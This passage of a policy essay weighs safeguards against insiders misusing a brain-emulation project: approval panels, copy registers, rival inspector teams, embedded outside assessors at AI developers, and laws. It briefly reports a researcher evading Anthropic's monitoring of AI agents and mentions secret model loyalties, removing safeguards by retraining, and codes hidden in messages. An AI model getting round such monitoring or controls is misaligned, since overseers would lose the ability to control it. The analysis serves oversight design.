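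Requiring several approvals helps only if the approvers are independent. Suppose a chief executive who wants to be uploaded first needs three people to agree, and each has a one in five chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 0.8%. If they all owe their jobs to the executive and react in the same way, the chance is 20%, the same as with one approver. Extra approvers also block more legitimate scans. If each independently refuses one legitimate request in ten, the panel will turn down 27% of legitimate requests.

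A ban on approving one's own scan is easy to evade, because two executives can approve each other's. A stronger rule would make the approvers, and whoever appoints them, ineligible for scanning until the project had scanned an agreed number of outsiders. But if the rule covered engineers too, the project could not scan the people best able to help debug the first emulation. The project could make an exception for one engineer if another organisation ran the computers and allowed only a few copies.

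Publishing the scanning order would make it hard for a leader to jump the queue, but the leader could still influence the criteria or the data behind it. In 2012, for example, German investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had falsified medical data to move their own patients up the waiting list for liver transplants. A lottery among qualified outside candidates would be harder to rig, as long as insiders didn't decide who qualified.

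Engineers might also scan someone other than the approved donor. An outside witness could guard against this by taking a tissue sample before the chemical preparation and comparing its DNA with the donor's. For AI models, Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Fingerprinting each scan would reveal tampering, but not an exact duplicate running on another machine.

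The project would need a reliable register of copies to catch duplicates. By the LessWrong memo's figures, each copy would draw about 14 megawatts, so an inspector could check the register against the electricity meter. If copies became a thousand times more efficient, each would draw about 14 kilowatts, and nobody would notice an extra one in a large data centre. The limit on copies should also cap their total computing power rather than their number, since a copy running at five times human speed does five times the work.

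Forethought considers senior executives the biggest security threat because they may already have dangerous permissions or be able to demand them, so it wants security that works even against the most senior insiders. An emulation project could encrypt every saved state and divide the key among several people, so nobody could start a copy alone. But engineers would need to start copies constantly while debugging, and the key holders' approval might soon become a formality. AI developers have a similar problem because their staff routinely retrain models for research, and any retraining could remove a model's safeguards.

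The best way to find such weaknesses is to attack the system deliberately. Forethought recommends having a team try, under realistic conditions, to insert a secret loyalty or gain access to a model without safeguards. At an emulation project, the team could try to start an unregistered copy using a dummy file. A test at Anthropic suggests this would be worthwhile. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside the company got past Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents with modest effort, though monitoring of the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

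### Monitoring teams made of rival copies

Shulman designed his joint inspection teams for treaties between rival groups. Each group contributes copies from its own lineage, meaning copies that all come from one scanned person or a set of related ones. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and they can all inspect the same sensory feeds. The team has independent alarms and regular resets, and its public messages are kept short so that no one can hide a code in them.

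This would make it harder to run hidden copies or build weapons secretly. But a single project would at first have no rival lineage to recruit inspectors from, so it would have to start with human inspectors.

Adding copies to the team does little to prevent collusion. Copies of one inspector would probably accept the same bribe, so corrupting a hundred would be little harder than corrupting one. The number of lineages matters much more. If each lineage independently has a 20% chance of joining a cover-up, the chance that all of them join is 4% with two lineages and about 0.03% with five.

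The host might also obtain a saved state of the other side's inspector and privately test thousands of bribes or threats on it. Shulman's protective program is meant to prevent this, but software can't fully protect a mind from whoever owns the computer it runs on. Both sides would have to trust the chips, which they might manage by building the machine together.

Resets also create a weakness because a monitor that forgets last month's visit may miss preparations that proceed in small steps. It could leave notes for its successor, but detailed notes would preserve the secrets that resets are meant to erase. Short messages also can't contain much evidence, so an accused government could dismiss an alarm as a mistake.

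Even if the monitors were honest, the coalition members who employ them might collude against everyone else. The system only protects members from one another. In Shulman's proposal, the teams would observe and test every citizen in the world for treaty violations, so a coalition that turned oppressive would already have a surveillance system.

Nuclear arms control provides some evidence about rival inspectors. American and Russian teams inspected each other's bases for years under the New START treaty, but the inspections depended on both governments continuing to allow them. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

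### Outside assessors at AI developers

In 2026, AI developers began giving outsiders internal access to assess them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared this to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

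Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under these terms, but it can require redactions in certain categories. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR had previously worked under stricter terms when it reviewed Anthropic's account of its risks. Anthropic could have vetoed the resulting paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers relied entirely on a report that the company had written.

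METR then did a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

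When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is modest evidence that an invited assessor can publish an unwelcome finding.

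OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce gets six weeks on site and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce isn't paid, and it can publish what access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

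Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Under a similar term, an emulation project's assessor would be almost useless to the public, because the first copies would all be internal. The project could also withhold the donor's name, which outsiders would most need to know, as private medical information.

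Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under a term quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Under a similar term at an uploading project, an assessor who learned of a secret scan from an engineer might have to establish it independently or wait for the employer to confirm it before publishing.

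Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Apollo's head of research was also complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

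The announced assignments mostly concern how models behave and how fast research moves, so assessors might not investigate an executive even with good access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that how to fund them is also unsettled. An emulation project could at least make checking whose brain it scans part of the assessors' contract from the start.

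### Refusals, whistleblowers and laws on internal use

Forethought wants developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. Anthropic adopted part of this in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Under the constitution, Claude must never help a person or group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models may not fit it, and a plotter would look for a model without the restriction.

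A project could write a constitution for its AI tools, though not for an emulated person, whose conscience is already formed. If AI traces the neurons and administers the computers, it could refuse to process a scan that the panel hadn't approved. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. These safeguards would restrain both engineers and executives, provided they couldn't replace the AI with a more obedient version.

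Staff who discover a plot also need a safe way to report it. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation in case other forms of transparency fail. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An emulation project could pressure its staff more directly, by controlling their place in the scanning order.

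California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. It also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

The law would do little about self-copying. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify. It also regulates AI models that developers train on broad data, which probably excludes a brain scan. An engineer outside the safety team might get no protection. A copy would get none, because no employment law recognises a copy as an employee.

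The European Union's AI Act has different gaps. It mostly applies once a provider puts a system on the market or into service, and it exempts systems built only for scientific research or used only for military and national security. Officials running a classified emulation project could claim the security exemption. A law written for emulation would therefore need to apply when a person is scanned, whether or not anyone planned to sell the result.

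### When the enforcer wants to break the rule

All these safeguards are weakest against the person who enforces them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, since some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. METR's November reports, published after Gyges wrote, show more willingness to disagree than the criticism might suggest, but Anthropic still controls METR's access.

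The rules for handling nuclear weapons are a stricter model. The American military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an improper act by the other. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together. There has been no known unauthorised launch anywhere, though nobody knows how many people would have attempted one without such rules.

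Checks like these can fail through carelessness. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber. Several people should have noticed, but the plane flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone did. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating. People who work together can pick up each other's bad habits instead of correcting them, and the same might happen to engineers who approve each other's scans.

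The two-person rule also doesn't bind the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Similarly, a rule that required two engineers to run each scan together would stop a rogue engineer, but an official with authority over both could still use it to be scanned first.

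Company law deals more directly with leaders who have a personal interest in a decision. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a director may do business with the company, but the deal is safer from legal challenge if directors or shareholders who know the facts and have no stake in the deal approve it. The equivalent for an emulation project would be approval of a scan by people who could not benefit from it.

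Courts sometimes enforce these rules against very powerful people. In 2011, a Delaware judge found that Southern Peru Copper had overpaid in 2005 for a mining company owned by its controlling shareholder, Grupo México, and ordered damages of about $2 billion including interest. A committee of supposedly independent directors had approved the deal. The remedy worked because money can be returned years later. After an illicit scan, a court could order the project to delete the copies, but it might struggle to find them all, and deletion might amount to killing people who had done nothing wrong.

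The rule failed much earlier at Enron, an energy company whose board waived its code of conduct in 1999 so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with the company. Fastow made tens of millions of dollars from them, and they helped hide the losses that led to Enron's collapse in 2001. An emulation project should expect requests for similar exceptions, probably on grounds of urgency, and a panel that can waive its own rule offers much less protection.

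Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but gives three reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader can't unilaterally abolish government oversight or terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. Other safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden and people understand why they exist. And some leaders may never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears.

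The first reason supports dividing an emulation project among organisations. One could own the scanner and another the computers, and the computer owner could refuse to run any file that the approval panel had not signed. A chief executive who wanted to be copied first would then have to corrupt a second company. This works well while an emulation needs a large data centre, but less well if the hardware gets cheap enough for the scanner's owner to buy.

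Dividing control among companies would not stop a head of state who could seize them all. Forethought therefore suggests giving other governments a say, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb on anyone else without each other's consent. The United States got British consent before bombing Japan. But by 1948 Britain had given up its veto, because it depended on American help and had little to bargain with. An allied government would probably keep its veto over scanning only if the project still needed something from it, such as chips or experts.

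Leaders might accept firm limits more readily before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them. Forethought argues that powerful people should want protection against coups while they are still unsure who would carry one out. At an emulation project, this means agreeing on the rules before the first scan works, because a faction that already has a copy has less reason to compromise.

### The cost of delay

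Safeguards take time and staff, and a less careful project might use that time to catch up. Shulman thought regulation could greatly disadvantage a country that adopted it alone. If emulations let economies double every few weeks, a less regulated country could soon gain overwhelming power, and others might abandon their rules to keep up. Forethought warns that overcautious rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, because the leader can truthfully say the rules reduce productivity.

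How much a delay from safeguards matters depends on the project's lead. If safeguards add three months, a project a year ahead still has nine months left. They would use up all of a three-month lead, which was Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the average gap between closed and open AI models.

Most of the scanning rules should delay the project by much less than three months. A scan takes about a year and the preparation takes weeks, so a panel could review candidates while technicians were still testing the equipment. Limits on running copies would slow the project more. If copies do most of the research, halving their computing power roughly halves the pace of research. A project in a hurry should therefore relax the limit on copies before the rules about whom to scan, especially if the people scanned come from several independent groups.

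The argument from rivals also assumes that it is better for the careful project to win. If that project has dropped its safeguards by then, outsiders have only the insiders' word that the winners will behave well. The case for a trusted first group has the same weakness. Insiders would be the main source of information about how close the rival was. A government body with its own intelligence could judge that more credibly, and any emergency exemption could expire unless people outside the project renewed it.

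Rules that bind every competitor would avoid most of the disadvantage. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, so that people stay involved in development. A similar law for emulation could limit how fast any project adds copies. It would be easier to enforce while each copy needs a large data centre. Covering foreign projects would require a treaty.
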